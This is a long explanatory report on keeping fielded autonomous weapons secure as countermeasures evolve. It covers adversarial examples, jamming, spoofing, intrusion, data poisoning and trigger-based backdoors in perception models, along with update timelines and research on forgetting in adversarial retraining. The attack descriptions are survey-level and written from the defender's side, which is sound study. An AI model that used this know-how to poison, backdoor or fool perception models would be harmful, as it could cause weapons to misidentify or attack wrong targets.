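# Updating autonomous weapons as attacks on them change

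## Why does an autonomous weapon need updates after it is fielded?

The US Department of Defense's directive on developing and using autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Israeli Harpy drone, which arguably meets this definition, could already find and destroy enemy radar transmitters on its own in the early 1990s. In February 2025, Russia deployed a drone called the V2U that can reportedly pick out and strike a target with no radio link to an operator, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

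The Pentagon distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It also recognises operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which select their own targets while a person watches and can stop them. These categories blur in practice because a military can choose to use a weapon with less autonomy than it is capable of. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission under supervision, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision on each target.

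It is unclear how many fully autonomous weapons are in use. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, says that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, but a few pages later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Public evidence about attacks on such weapons is correspondingly limited. Most of it comes from research on self-driving cars and image classifiers, and from remotely piloted drones in the war in Ukraine.

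Fielding a weapon means putting it into operational use, as opposed to testing or experimenting with it. An enemy can then watch how the weapon behaves and look for ways to make it fail, called countermeasures. A security update changes the fielded system's data, model, code or settings to defend against them.

### From sensor to strike

An autonomous weapon senses its surroundings with cameras, infrared cameras, radar, or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The sensor data goes to a perception model, software that outputs what is present and where, usually with a confidence score. Developers usually train the model on many labelled pictures rather than writing down what a tank looks like, and it learns whatever patterns separate the pictures of tanks from the rest.

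Decision rules then turn the model's output into action. They might check whether the object is a permitted type of target, whether it is inside the permitted area, and whether the confidence score is high enough. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break it off or get more input from an operator. Other software steers the weapon. Communications links carry orders, video and navigation signals. The operator uses controls to switch functions on and off.

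An autonomous weapon's parts depend on each other. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, reviews 237 papers on attacks and defences, mostly for vehicles, robots and general computer vision. It stresses that each stage's output feeds straight into the next with little human checking, so an error in perception passes into planning and then into movement. A weapon can therefore fail completely even when most of its parts work correctly.

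An autonomous weapon needs updates after it is fielded because an enemy can disguise its equipment in ways the weapon doesn't recognise. McKee and Colclough (2025), two US Army officers, describe a scenario of this kind in *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, a post for the Lieber Institute at West Point. In the scenario, which comes from a May 2025 symposium on the law of future warfare, an enemy puts tires on its tanks. The sensors of the friendly force's autonomous weapons stop recognising the tanks as military objectives, and a software update follows. The lawyers and engineers at the symposium then asked how a force can keep up with an enemy that keeps adapting. McKee and Colclough think forces should sometimes update such weapons in hours rather than weeks or months, and they ask when an update needs a new legal review.

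The scenario was a hypothetical exercise for discussion, and it does not specify which sensor was involved or what the update changed. The failure was probably in the perception model. The camera may deliver a sharp picture, and the rule "engage tanks in this area" may be exactly what the commander wants, but the rule applies only if the model outputs "tank".

### How an enemy can make it fail

The Pentagon's directive lists many possible causes of weapon failure, and many are enemy actions: decoys, jamming, spoofing, cyber-attacks and infiltration of the supply chain. These attacks affect the weapon at different points.

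The oldest countermeasures are decoys, which present false targets, and camouflage, which hides real ones. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a legal study of countermeasures against military AI, gives the examples of smokescreens, which spoil the aim of laser-guided munitions, and thermal camouflage, which hides people and vehicles from infrared cameras. Smoke blocks the sensor's line of sight. A good decoy doesn't interfere with the sensor, but the perception model mistakes it for a real target.

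An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it. In a digital attack, the attacker starts with an image x₀ and looks for a small change δ that makes the model give a wrong answer for x₀ + δ. The size of δ must stay below a limit ε so that a person doesn't notice the change. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues list success rates of 90 to 99 percent for one standard method, even when it may shift each pixel by no more than about 3 percent of its range.

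A physical object that fools a vision system is harder to build, because it has to work at different angles and distances and in different light. In 2017, though, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle with around 90 percent certainty, even after they rotated it. Another group made a vision system misread stop signs by putting stickers on them. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how well such attacks work outside the laboratory.

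In an article for IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks argued that patterns made to deceive a classifier threaten military systems outside the laboratory, even if such patterns don't arise by themselves on ordinary streets. An enemy has the time and motive to build them. Armies also want to send robots to places that are too dangerous for soldiers, where the enemy has the most control over what the robots' sensors pick up.

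The tires fall somewhere between camouflage and an adversarial example. Nobody needs to compute where to put them, and the model may fail simply because its training pictures included no tanks with tires on them. Kwik points out that labelled pictures of infantry fighting vehicles, unlike those of dogs, are not plentiful. Training on new pictures may well fill that kind of gap, but it helps less against a computed pattern, because the attacker can compute another one against the new model.

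Jamming drowns a signal in noise, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. Most drones in Ukraine depend on a continuous link to a pilot, and CSIS describes them falling out of the sky or drifting off course when electronic warfare cuts it. This is a large part of why both sides want autonomy. A drone that finds its own target does not need the pilot's link, but it depends much more on its perception model, so the enemy has a reason to move from jamming the link to fooling the model, for example with tires. Jamming also remains a threat to an autonomous weapon, since it can block satellite navigation or an operator's order to stop. Researchers have demonstrated spoofing against satellite navigation and lidar. False position data could be especially harmful to a weapon whose rules confine it to a certain area, because the weapon would apply its rules to the wrong piece of ground.

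Intrusion means breaking into the software itself. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, Vignard pointed out that computer code is what makes a weapon autonomous, which ties these weapons to cyber operations. In a public example involving cars, researchers injected false messages into the internal network that a car's electronic units use to exchange commands. An intruder who gets that far into a weapon may not need to fool the perception model, because the decision rules, the communications and the operator's controls are also code. Kwik discusses the worst case, in which a hacker takes over the weapon and directs it at civilians or its owner's troops.

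Poisoning happens earlier, while developers are building the model. The attacker slips altered examples into the training data, and the model learns from them. A backdoor is a refined form of poisoning in which the model works normally until a chosen trigger appears, then gives the answer the attacker wants. In one experiment that Kwik describes, researchers trained a model for reading handwritten numbers so that it would output "8" whenever a particular pixel appeared in the bottom-right corner of the image.

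Poisoning a model can take little access. An attacker can leave altered pictures on the internet and wait for a careless developer to collect them. Hired labelers could also tamper with the data, and the Pentagon has used gig workers to label data for drones. Locking the model after training gives no protection, because it already contains the fault. Ordinary tests may miss the fault because nothing goes wrong until the trigger appears. If a whole fleet runs on copies of one model, the same trigger works on every weapon in it.

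Danks proposes keeping people involved as a remedy for adversarial examples, since a person can tell a turtle from a rifle. An autonomous weapon largely lacks that remedy when it selects a target. A gunner who learns that the enemy is putting tires on tanks can apply that knowledge to the next tank. If the tires fool a locked model, one whose parameters do not change between official updates, it and every copy of it will keep making the same mistake until someone changes the system.

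### What an update can change

An update can change any of several layers of the system. The scenario does not specify which one the engineers changed, and a fix for the tires could plausibly go into any of them.

| Layer | What it contains | A possible fix for the tires | Effort and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | Confidence thresholds, permitted areas, time limits | Accept a lower confidence score for "tank" | Least work, but a lower threshold also lets in more false targets |
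| Threat library | Stored descriptions of known targets and threats, such as radar signals or heat patterns | Add an entry for a tank with tires | Little work if the weapon uses such a library; helps only against what is in it |
| Model parameters | The numbers a model learns in training | Retrain on pictures of tanks with tires | Needs new labelled data; may change the model's answers on unrelated objects |
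| Program code | Decision rules, sensor processing, communications, security functions | Compare the camera's result with radar before ruling out a tank | Needs engineers and careful testing; a bug can spread to other functions |
| Hardware | Sensors, processors, radios | Fit a sensor that the tires affect less | Slowest and dearest, since someone must refit every weapon; the model may need retraining for the new data |

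Effort rises roughly from the top of the table to the bottom, but risk does not always rise with it. Lowering a threshold means changing one number, yet that change may determine whether the weapon fires at a truck carrying tires. If only a setting makes a weapon wait for an operator's consent, changing that setting turns a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one without changing the model or the hardware.

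Retraining poses a different problem, because the only way to find out what it has changed is to test the new model. An engineer can read a changed line of code and work out much of what it affects, but nobody can do that with millions of changed parameters. The new model may recognise tanks with tires on them but do slightly worse on tanks under netting, or lose some of its resistance to earlier attacks.

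The type of attack helps determine whether a weapon needs new code, a new or retrained model, different settings, or new hardware. Fixing a software flaw that lets intruders in requires new code. A poisoned model must be retrained on clean data or replaced, because changing its confidence threshold will not remove a backdoor. Against jamming, a settings change may be enough if the weapon is already equipped to use another frequency or means of navigation. Otherwise, it needs new hardware.

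An autonomous weapon has to change to stay secure, but the evidence that it is safe and robust comes from tests on the version before the change. The Pentagon's directive requires testers to confirm that the software can be reprogrammed rapidly on new data. It also requires appropriate testing of any change made after the initial operational tests, to make sure that the change has not degraded critical safety features. Suppose that testers had measured how often the original model mistook a bus or a tractor for a tank. Once engineers retrain the model to cope with tires, that figure describes software that the weapon no longer runs. Repeating every test would replace the lost evidence, but the weapon would fail to recognise the enemy's tanks in the meantime. Skipping the tests would get the fix out sooner, but nobody would know how often the updated weapon mistakes a bus for a tank.

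## How fast do attacks change, and how fast can fixes follow?

The harm from waiting for a tested fix depends on how long the wait lasts and how soon the enemy finds another attack. The exposure window is the time from an attack's first use to the installation of a working fix. In electronic warfare, the contest over radar and radio signals, armed forces have been trying to shorten this window since the Cold War.

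### Reprogramming aircraft against new signals

Many military aircraft carry a receiver that checks incoming radar signals against a threat library. When an enemy radar starts transmitting in a new way, the aircraft may not recognise it. The usual fix is to update the library, called a mission data file, which helps the aircraft and its crew identify, locate and counter threats.

The U.S. Air Force manual *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021) divides reprogramming into four steps. Analysts detect that a signal has changed, engineers work out how the change affects each system, a reprogramming centre writes new data or software, and units receive it. The first sign of trouble can come from intelligence agencies, or from aircrew who report after a mission that their equipment didn't respond properly. The centre may decide against an update if different tactics would be enough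 or if only new hardware would help.

In an emergency, the centre stops all other work and works around the clock. An urgent change must reach the field within 72 hours, while routine changes wait for the next scheduled batch. These are rules rather than measured times. The centre's 72-hour goal also starts only once somebody has validated the change, so it excludes the time the enemy used the new signal before anyone noticed.

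Since 2021 most of this work has belonged to the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which reprograms more than 70 systems, according to Breaking Defense (2023). DefenseScoop (2024) reported that a fix could take weeks to months during the Cold War, because the signal had to go back to a laboratory and the fix back to the field. Colonel Joshua Koslov, then the wing's commander, set a goal of three hours for the most important threats. In June 2024 he told a conference that more than half of the systems were near or under three hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Slashed EW Update Time From Weeks to Hours*.

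Koslov based that claim on an exercise and didn't specify which systems met which times. Breaking Defense thought the most modern electronics probably did best, since some older systems need extensive custom work for every change. Aronson's *Rapid Raven 24-1*, the wing's official account of the exercise, says it started with an emergency request about a new transmitter, so the participants already knew there was something to fix. Koslov's successor said in 2025 that the wing had halved the time for reprogramming waveforms in some cases, but the article that reports this, Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development*, gives no times in hours or days.

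### Retraining a model in days

Adding a signal to a library is easier than retraining a perception model. The closest public figures for retraining come from the US Navy, which uses underwater drones with sonar to search for mines. A model that can tell mines from fish traps on a sandy seabed may do badly on a rocky one, and an enemy can lay mines the model wasn't trained on.

Nick Ksiazek, the Marine Corps major leading the project, told Bloomberg in 2024 that deploying an updated model used to take six months and now took less than a week. The Navy could send the model to a surfaced drone without taking it out of the water. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports a similar reduction, from six months to a few days, at an exercise in the fall of 2023.

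Domino Data Lab, a contractor on the project, claims that retraining fell from 12 months to six days and deployment from six months to six days. If deployment starts only after retraining ends, a new model would still take about 12 days to reach a drone. In 2026 the Navy signed a $99.7 million deal with the company to cut the time needed to train its minesweepers on new mines from months to days, according to *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones* (Tom's Hardware). The Navy intends to use the software in the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran has mined.

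These figures all come from officials or a company selling the service. They still make it plausible that a military can retrain and deliver a recognition model within two weeks once it has the data and software. But errors are less dangerous in mine-hunting than in attacking targets. Sailors review the images, and a drone that mistakes a fish trap for a mine doesn't fire at it, although a missed mine can still sink a ship.

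### Drones and jammers in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides evidence of how fast an enemy changes its methods. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, describes one very fast response. On 7 March 2024 Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert on military radio, documented Russian attack drones that trailed a thin fibre-optic cable. The pilot steered through the cable, so there was no radio link to jam. Ukrainians had built their own version a week later.

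The week covers only part of an exposure window. It starts when Beskrestnov documented the drones, which may be later than their first use, and it ends with a copy rather than a defence. Ukrainian soldiers still couldn't jam the Russian drones and began shooting them down with shotguns. The copy also had earlier work to build on. One interviewee told Molloy that their company had made a fibre-optic drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000, and that cable production grew only in 2024 and 2025. Replacing most of the older drones took much longer than making the first copy. By September 2026, fibre-optic drones made up 70 percent of those that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026).

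In 2023, radio-controlled drones mainly used two frequencies, 868 and 915 megahertz. Between 2024 and 2025 they spread across a range from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. A drone maker can move to a new frequency by fitting different radio parts, but defenders then need jammers for the whole range. Molloy reports that they still don't have enough to cover it. Both sides also gave drones software that guides them through the last part of the flight without a link to the pilot.

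Russia has made several changes at once to its long-range Shahed drones, which it builds as the Geran. The drones navigate largely by satellite, and Ukraine jams the signals. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front*, reported that in September 2026 Russia was about to fit the drones with 20-element antennas to resist the jamming. Livingstone (2026), in *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming*, reported that by early November intelligence officials and experts were saying Ukraine needed roughly twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded drone.

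*Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) describes Gerans that navigate by stored pictures of the terrain. Extra jammers won't help much against these drones because they depend less on satellites. Russia has also put jammers on some Shaheds to disrupt the small drones that Ukraine sends up to intercept them, according to an interview with a Ukrainian deputy defence minister cited in Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*.

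Ukraine's defence against jet-powered drones is one of the few cases with figures for how well a response worked. *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) reports that nearly half of these drones escaped interception at the start of summer 2026. In early October they were still getting past nearly half of Ukraine's air defences, and the country's leadership set new tasks for electronic warfare (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine’s war leadership sets new electronic warfare tasks*). Interception had improved by the end of that month (Euronews, 2026, *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions*), and by early December the Ukrainian General Staff put the rate at 77.4 percent. The recovery took about half a year, and more than one drone in five was still getting through. These are a combatant's own figures, and they don't show which of Ukraine's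 changes improved interception.

A countermeasure can also take effect almost overnight. On 1 February 2026 SpaceX blocked Russian forces in Ukraine from using its Starlink satellite internet. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, soon judged that the block was already making it harder for Russia to hit Ukrainian supply lines at long range. Russia was still looking for a replacement.

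Estimates of the typical cycle range from a week to several months. The drone analyst Samuel Bendett, cited by the think tank CEPA, concluded that the two sides developed new drones and defences every two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko put the cycle at a few months, occasionally a few weeks. Maria Berlinska, who heads a Ukrainian drone project, said in September 2026 that technology at the front could change within several months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*. One of Molloy's interviewees spoke of weekly changes, while Molloy gives four to six weeks for a major modification to a long-range drone.

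The people who gave these figures are probably counting different things. A unit might change its tactics every week, use a new frequency for a couple of months and fly the same airframe for a year. The figures are also judgments by people close to the war, and nobody has defined when a cycle starts or ends.

Most of this evidence concerns radio links, navigation and new types of drone rather than tricks that fool a perception model. Molloy mentions decoys, camouflage and materials that hide equipment from several kinds of sensor, but doesn't say how quickly they change. Such disguises could change faster than antennas, because a crew can put tires on a tank in an afternoon without waiting for a factory.

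### Getting battlefield footage to developers

Engineers can retrain a model against a new disguise only if they have pictures of it. In Ukraine, thousands of cameras and infrared sensors record tanks, artillery, infantry and drones, and a government platform called Avengers AI Labs makes the images available for training. The defence ministry says that systems trained on this data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70 percent of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Up to 12 British companies are to get access to five million frames, which they must use inside Ukraine's protected system (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*).

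Ukraine also has a secure environment, the Dataroom, where its own defence companies can train and check their algorithms (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). Russia's defence ministry says that more than 40 organisations have joined a similar platform, according to the state media outlet Sputnik (2026, *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI*).

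Shared data should speed up the response to a new disguise, because several companies can start work without each collecting its own pictures. But these figures cover only how much footage there is and how widely the systems are used, not how quickly a new disguise leads to a better model in the field. The 30 percent of targets that the Ukrainian systems don't help identify may include the ones that developers most need to see. If a model ignores a disguised tank, a person has to find the tank in the video and label it. The enemy can also try to poison the training data by staging what the cameras record.

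### More flaws in ordinary software

An autonomous weapon may run some commercial software, and flaws in that software can let intruders in. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year.

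Attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws. That share has stayed fairly steady while the total has doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has also doubled, to roughly 1,400 so far in 2026. Nobody can tell from the total how many affect weapons, because that depends on what each weapon contains. Molloy reports that Ukrainian drones still rely heavily on Chinese processors and microelectronics, and that some drones in the war connect through commercial mobile networks.

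Each relevant flaw starts another period in which a weapon is exposed to attack. The supplier may publish a patch quickly, but the weapon's maker still has to find out whether the weapon uses the affected component and whether the patch interferes with anything else. Meanwhile, attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it repairs, so an unpatched weapon may be in more danger after the patch is released than before.

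### Where the time goes

A fix for the tires would go through roughly eight stages.

| Stage | What happens | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Somebody realises that weapons are ignoring tanks | A weapon that misses a target may leave no sign of it |
| Diagnose | Engineers trace the failure to the tires | A drone that explodes may destroy its own sensor records |
| Collect data | Units film tanks with tires, and people label the pictures | There are few examples at first |
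| Retrain | Developers train the model on the new pictures | The first attempts may fail |
| Test | Testers try the new model on tires and on everything else | Realistic test sites are scarce |
| Approve | Officials accept the new version | Reviewers may have a queue |
| Deliver | The force sends the model to its units | The enemy may be jamming the links |
| Install | Crews load the model onto each weapon | Some weapons are in storage or already on missions |

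Stages can overlap. The Air Force, for example, lets its reprogramming centres start on a fix before intelligence analysts have confirmed a new signal. The exposure window can therefore be shorter than the eight stages added together, but not shorter than the time it takes to notice the attack.

Testing a fix can easily take longer than writing it. In June 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit brought drones and radios from five companies to Alaska and tried to jam them (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*). The organisers wanted to see whether engineers could improve their systems overnight. Several companies struggled at first to follow targets and fly their routes, but made progress during the four-day event. Most small companies have no such place to test, and any test that interferes with GPS or communications needs official approval, so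 a fix written overnight could wait weeks for a test range.

If a change needs a legal review, getting approval can add another delay. McKee and Colclough argue in their Lieber Institute post that the US Army's centralised review process can't keep pace with innovation at the front.

Delivering and installing an update can be quick for a single machine. In a proof-of-concept test, the U.S. Air Force sent new electronic-warfare data to an E-3G surveillance aircraft in flight, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. The Air Force's goal for one fighter wing, set in a supplement to its manual, is to reprogram the first system within two hours of local approval. That goal covers only the first system, and the enemy can keep using the attack against every weapon that still runs the old version.

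The Pentagon plans to put its scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, whose mission is partly to "operationalize adaptation". The command isn't due to reach initial capability until October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the speed of fixes and the frequency of attacks combine. Suppose that new attacks arrive at random, one every 30 days on average, and that each takes D days to fix, counted from its first use. At any given moment, the weapon faces an unfixed attack if at least one attack began during the previous D days. With random arrivals, the chance that none did is exp(−D/30). The share of time with at least one unfixed attack is therefore

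1 − exp(−D/30).

This comes to about 6 percent if a fix takes two days, 28 percent if it takes ten and 86 percent if it takes 60. It depends only on the ratio between the time to fix an attack and the average time between attacks. The next table replaces the 30-day average with 14 and 90 days, roughly the ends of Bendett's range. That range describes new drones and defences, though, rather than attacks on a perception model.

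| Time to fix each attack | New attack every 14 days | Every 30 days | Every 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 13% | 6% | 2% |
| 10 days | 51% | 28% | 11% |
| 60 days | 99% | 86% | 49% |

A fast repair achieves little if nobody notices the attack for days. With one attack every 30 days, a three-hour window between attack and fix would leave the weapon vulnerable only 0.4 percent of the time. If noticing the attack takes ten days and everything else takes three hours, the figure rises to about 29 percent. Cutting those three hours to one would barely change it.

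The formula still holds if fixes take different amounts of time, with D as the average. A few slow fixes can largely determine the result. If nine fixes take two days each and the tenth takes 82, perhaps because it needs new hardware, the average is ten days and the weapon is vulnerable 28 percent of the time.

The weakest assumption is that attacks arrive at random, since an enemy chooses when to use them. The enemy may save several for the first day of an offensive, and according to Breaking Defense, adversaries will probably switch on signals in wartime that they have hidden in peacetime. A weapon might therefore be vulnerable for only a small share of the year but still fail on the day that matters most.

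An enemy may also respond to each fix with a new attack. If each fix takes D days, the enemy always responds G days later, and it uses one attack at a time, the weapon is vulnerable for a share D/(D + G) of the time. If the enemy responds in two days, the weapon is vulnerable 83 percent of the time with ten-day fixes and still 50 percent of the time with two-day fixes.

The formula also assumes that engineers can work on every attack at once. If a single team needs 60 days for each fix and a new attack arrives every 30 days, the backlog keeps growing. The formula also treats all attacks as equally serious, although one may fool a few weapons in a single area and another may disable the whole fleet.

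Finally, the formula assumes that fixes are permanent. If retraining makes the model less resistant to an older attack, the enemy can reuse that attack instead of inventing a new one.

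## Why does training against a new attack weaken protection against old ones?

A model retrained against a new attack can lose much of its resistance to earlier ones. Researchers call this forgetting, and it results from how training works.

A perception model's defences against different attacks all depend on the same parameters. In adversarial training, developers apply an attack to the training pictures, run the altered pictures through the model and compute a loss, a number that rises as the model's answers get worse. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. If every picture carries the new attack, the loss doesn't depend on how well the model resists the old one, so training does nothing to prevent changes that ruin the old defence.

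A toy example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a model scores each object on two cues, its shape in a camera and its heat in an infrared camera. The model multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the results and calls the object a tank if the total is above 0.5. Training keeps the sum of the two weights at 1. An undisguised tank has the value 1 on both cues. Thermal camouflage cuts the heat cue to 0.2, and tires cut the shape cue to 0.2.

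| Training | Weight on shape | Weight on heat | Score with thermal camouflage | Score with tires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against thermal camouflage | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Then against tires alone | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Against both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Equal weights would recognise both disguised tanks. Retraining only on tanks with tires moves the weights past equal, toward heat, because each shift raises those tanks' scores. The same shift lowers the score of a thermally camouflaged tank, but the training data contains none. With equal weights, however, each disguised tank scores 0.60 instead of 0.84, so a slightly better disguise would get through. A tank with both disguises scores 0.2 whatever the weights are.

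Real models have far more cues, and researchers usually describe the problem in terms of decision boundaries. A decision boundary is the set of possible pictures at which the model's answer switches from one class to another. Adversarial training pushes the boundary away from the training pictures in the directions in which the attack can move them. Further training moves the boundary again and may bring it close to the pictures in a direction that an old attack uses. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, treat preventing this forgetting as the same problem as keeping the old boundary in place.

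Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, studied how a model internally represents altered pictures. After ordinary adversarial training, dogs altered with one attack formed a different cluster from dogs altered with another, although the correct answer was "dog" for both. Zhou and Hua think that learning the new cluster makes the model lose the old one. Their plots fit that explanation but don't prove it.

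### A formal goal for the defender

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that no single model is likely to withstand every attack anyone will invent. They cite a benchmark in which the best defence was only 3.3 percent accurate against the worst attack. They therefore propose judging a defence by how it performs over time, as attacks appear and the defender updates the model. They call their goal continual adaptive robustness.

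The definition starts with the set of attacks the defender knows at time t, K_D(t), and the set the enemy knows, K_A(t). Both sets can only grow. L(M, K) is the error of model M against a set of attacks K. For security uses, L is most naturally the worst-case error, where the enemy uses whichever attack in K works best on each picture. This error is 1 minus the union accuracy.

The defender has two tolerances, δₖ for known attacks and a larger one, δᵤ, for new ones, as well as a grace period Δt in which to update the model. The model at time t, Mₜ, must meet these conditions:

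- While the enemy knows an attack that the defender doesn't, L(Mₜ, K_A(t)) ≤ δᵤ.
- For a time Δt after the defender learns of a new attack, L(Mₜ, K_D(t)) ≤ δᵤ.
- At all other times, L(Mₜ, K_D(t)) ≤ δₖ.

The error on unaltered pictures must also stay below a limit of its own throughout.

Suppose δₖ is 0.2, δᵤ is 0.5 and Δt is ten days. For ten days after engineers learn about the tires, the model may fail on up to half of the pictures. After that it must get at least 80 percent right, even if the enemy can choose between tires and every earlier attack. An update that protects against the tires but brings back an old weakness fails the test, because the enemy can still choose the old attack.

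Like the Air Force's 72-hour goal, the grace period starts only when the defender learns of the attack, and the definition sets no limit on how long that takes.

### Four attacks in a row

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested how close different training methods come to this goal. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. They trained a network against one attack for 100 epochs, or passes through the training pictures. They then introduced three more attacks, one at a time, and after each they fine-tuned the network for 10 epochs, continuing from its current parameters instead of starting again.

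The four attacks alter pictures in different ways:

- The total-change attack (ℓ₂) can alter any pixels, within a limit on the combined size of the changes.
- The warping attack (StAdv) shifts parts of the picture slightly.
- The per-pixel attack (ℓ∞) can alter every pixel, but each by no more than about 3 percent of its range.
- The recolouring attack (ReColor) changes the colours.

The next table shows the results of fine-tuning only on the newest attack. Each figure is the percentage of test pictures the model classified correctly.

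| Latest training | Unaltered | Total-change | Warping | Per-pixel | Recolouring | Union of attacks known so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total-change | 91.2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 69.7 |
| Warping | 80.9 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| Per-pixel | 88.0 | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 | 8.0 |
| Recolouring | 90.4 | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 2.5 |

Fine-tuning on warping cut accuracy against the total-change attack from 69.7 to 45.5 percent. Two updates later, accuracy against warping had dropped from 54.5 to 3.9 percent, almost as low as before the model trained on warping. An enemy who could choose among the four attacks would have beaten the final model on more than 97 percent of the pictures.

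How much a model forgets depends on which attacks follow each other in training. The model regained resistance to the total-change attack when it trained on the per-pixel attack, probably because both make small changes to pixel values, whereas warping moves the pixels.

Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 80.9 to 90.4 percent over the last two updates, while union accuracy fell from 41.1 to 2.5 percent. An engineer who tested the model only on unaltered pictures would have concluded that both updates improved it.

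The network could learn more than one defence. In a second experiment, Dai and colleagues began with the per-pixel attack and then introduced warping. Fine-tuning on warping alone cut accuracy against the per-pixel attack from 51.4 to 31.1 percent. Fine-tuning on both attacks kept it between 44 and 45 percent, and the model resisted warping about as well as it did after fine-tuning on warping alone. The extra loss therefore came from leaving the old attack out of the training. In the main experiment, training on only the newest attack for 25 epochs per update instead of 10 didn't help, and the final union accuracy was 1.9 percent.

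### Limiting how far an attack can move the output

Dai and colleagues also derived a mathematical limit on how differently a model can perform under two attacks. A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into an answer. Let h(x) be the list of scores for picture x, and let C₁(x) and C₂(x) be the altered versions of x that two attacks can produce. L₁ and L₂ are the model's average losses under the two attacks, with L₁ the larger. For n randomly drawn pictures, the following holds with probability at least 1 − ρ:

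L₁ − L₂ ≤ M₁ × (1/n) Σ [ max‖h(x₁′) − h(x)‖ + max‖h(x₂′) − h(x)‖ ] + D

The sum runs over the n pictures, x₁′ ranges over C₁(x), and x₂′ ranges over C₂(x). Each term inside the brackets is the furthest that one attack can move the scores for a picture. M₁ limits how fast the loss can change when the scores change. D accounts for sampling error from using only n pictures. It equals M₂√(ln(2/ρ)/2n), where M₂ is the largest possible loss. If the loss can't exceed 1, then 10,000 pictures and 95 percent confidence (ρ = 0.05) give a D of about 0.014.

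The proof first uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, to show that the gap in the sample is within D of the true gap. By the definition of M₁, the gap in the sample is at most M₁ times the average distance between the scores under the two attacks. That distance is at most the sum of the average distances from each attack's scores to the scores for the unaltered picture, which gives the two terms in the brackets.

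If neither attack can move the scores far, the model must perform about equally well under both. Dai and colleagues therefore penalize large changes in the scores. For each training picture, they search for the altered version that moves the scores furthest and add that distance, multiplied by a chosen strength λ, to the loss.

The formula limits only the gap between two losses. A model that gave every picture the same scores would have no gap but would be useless, so the penalty has to be used alongside the ordinary loss. The formula also describes a single model. As Dai and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't compare the model before and after an update, so it can't prove that the penalty prevents forgetting. When they fine-tune only on the newest attack, the penalty covers only the score shifts that this attack causes. It may also reduce the shifts from old attacks, but only an experiment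 can show that.

In the main experiment, the penalty helped a great deal at first. Dai and colleagues used it while training a model against the total-change attack. Before the model had trained on any warped pictures, it classified 48.2 percent of them correctly, compared with 2.1 percent without the penalty. Its union accuracy over all four attacks was 31.3 percent instead of 1.2 percent. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by less than two points. When they then fine-tuned the model on warping alone, its accuracy against the total-change attack fell by about 8 points instead of 24.

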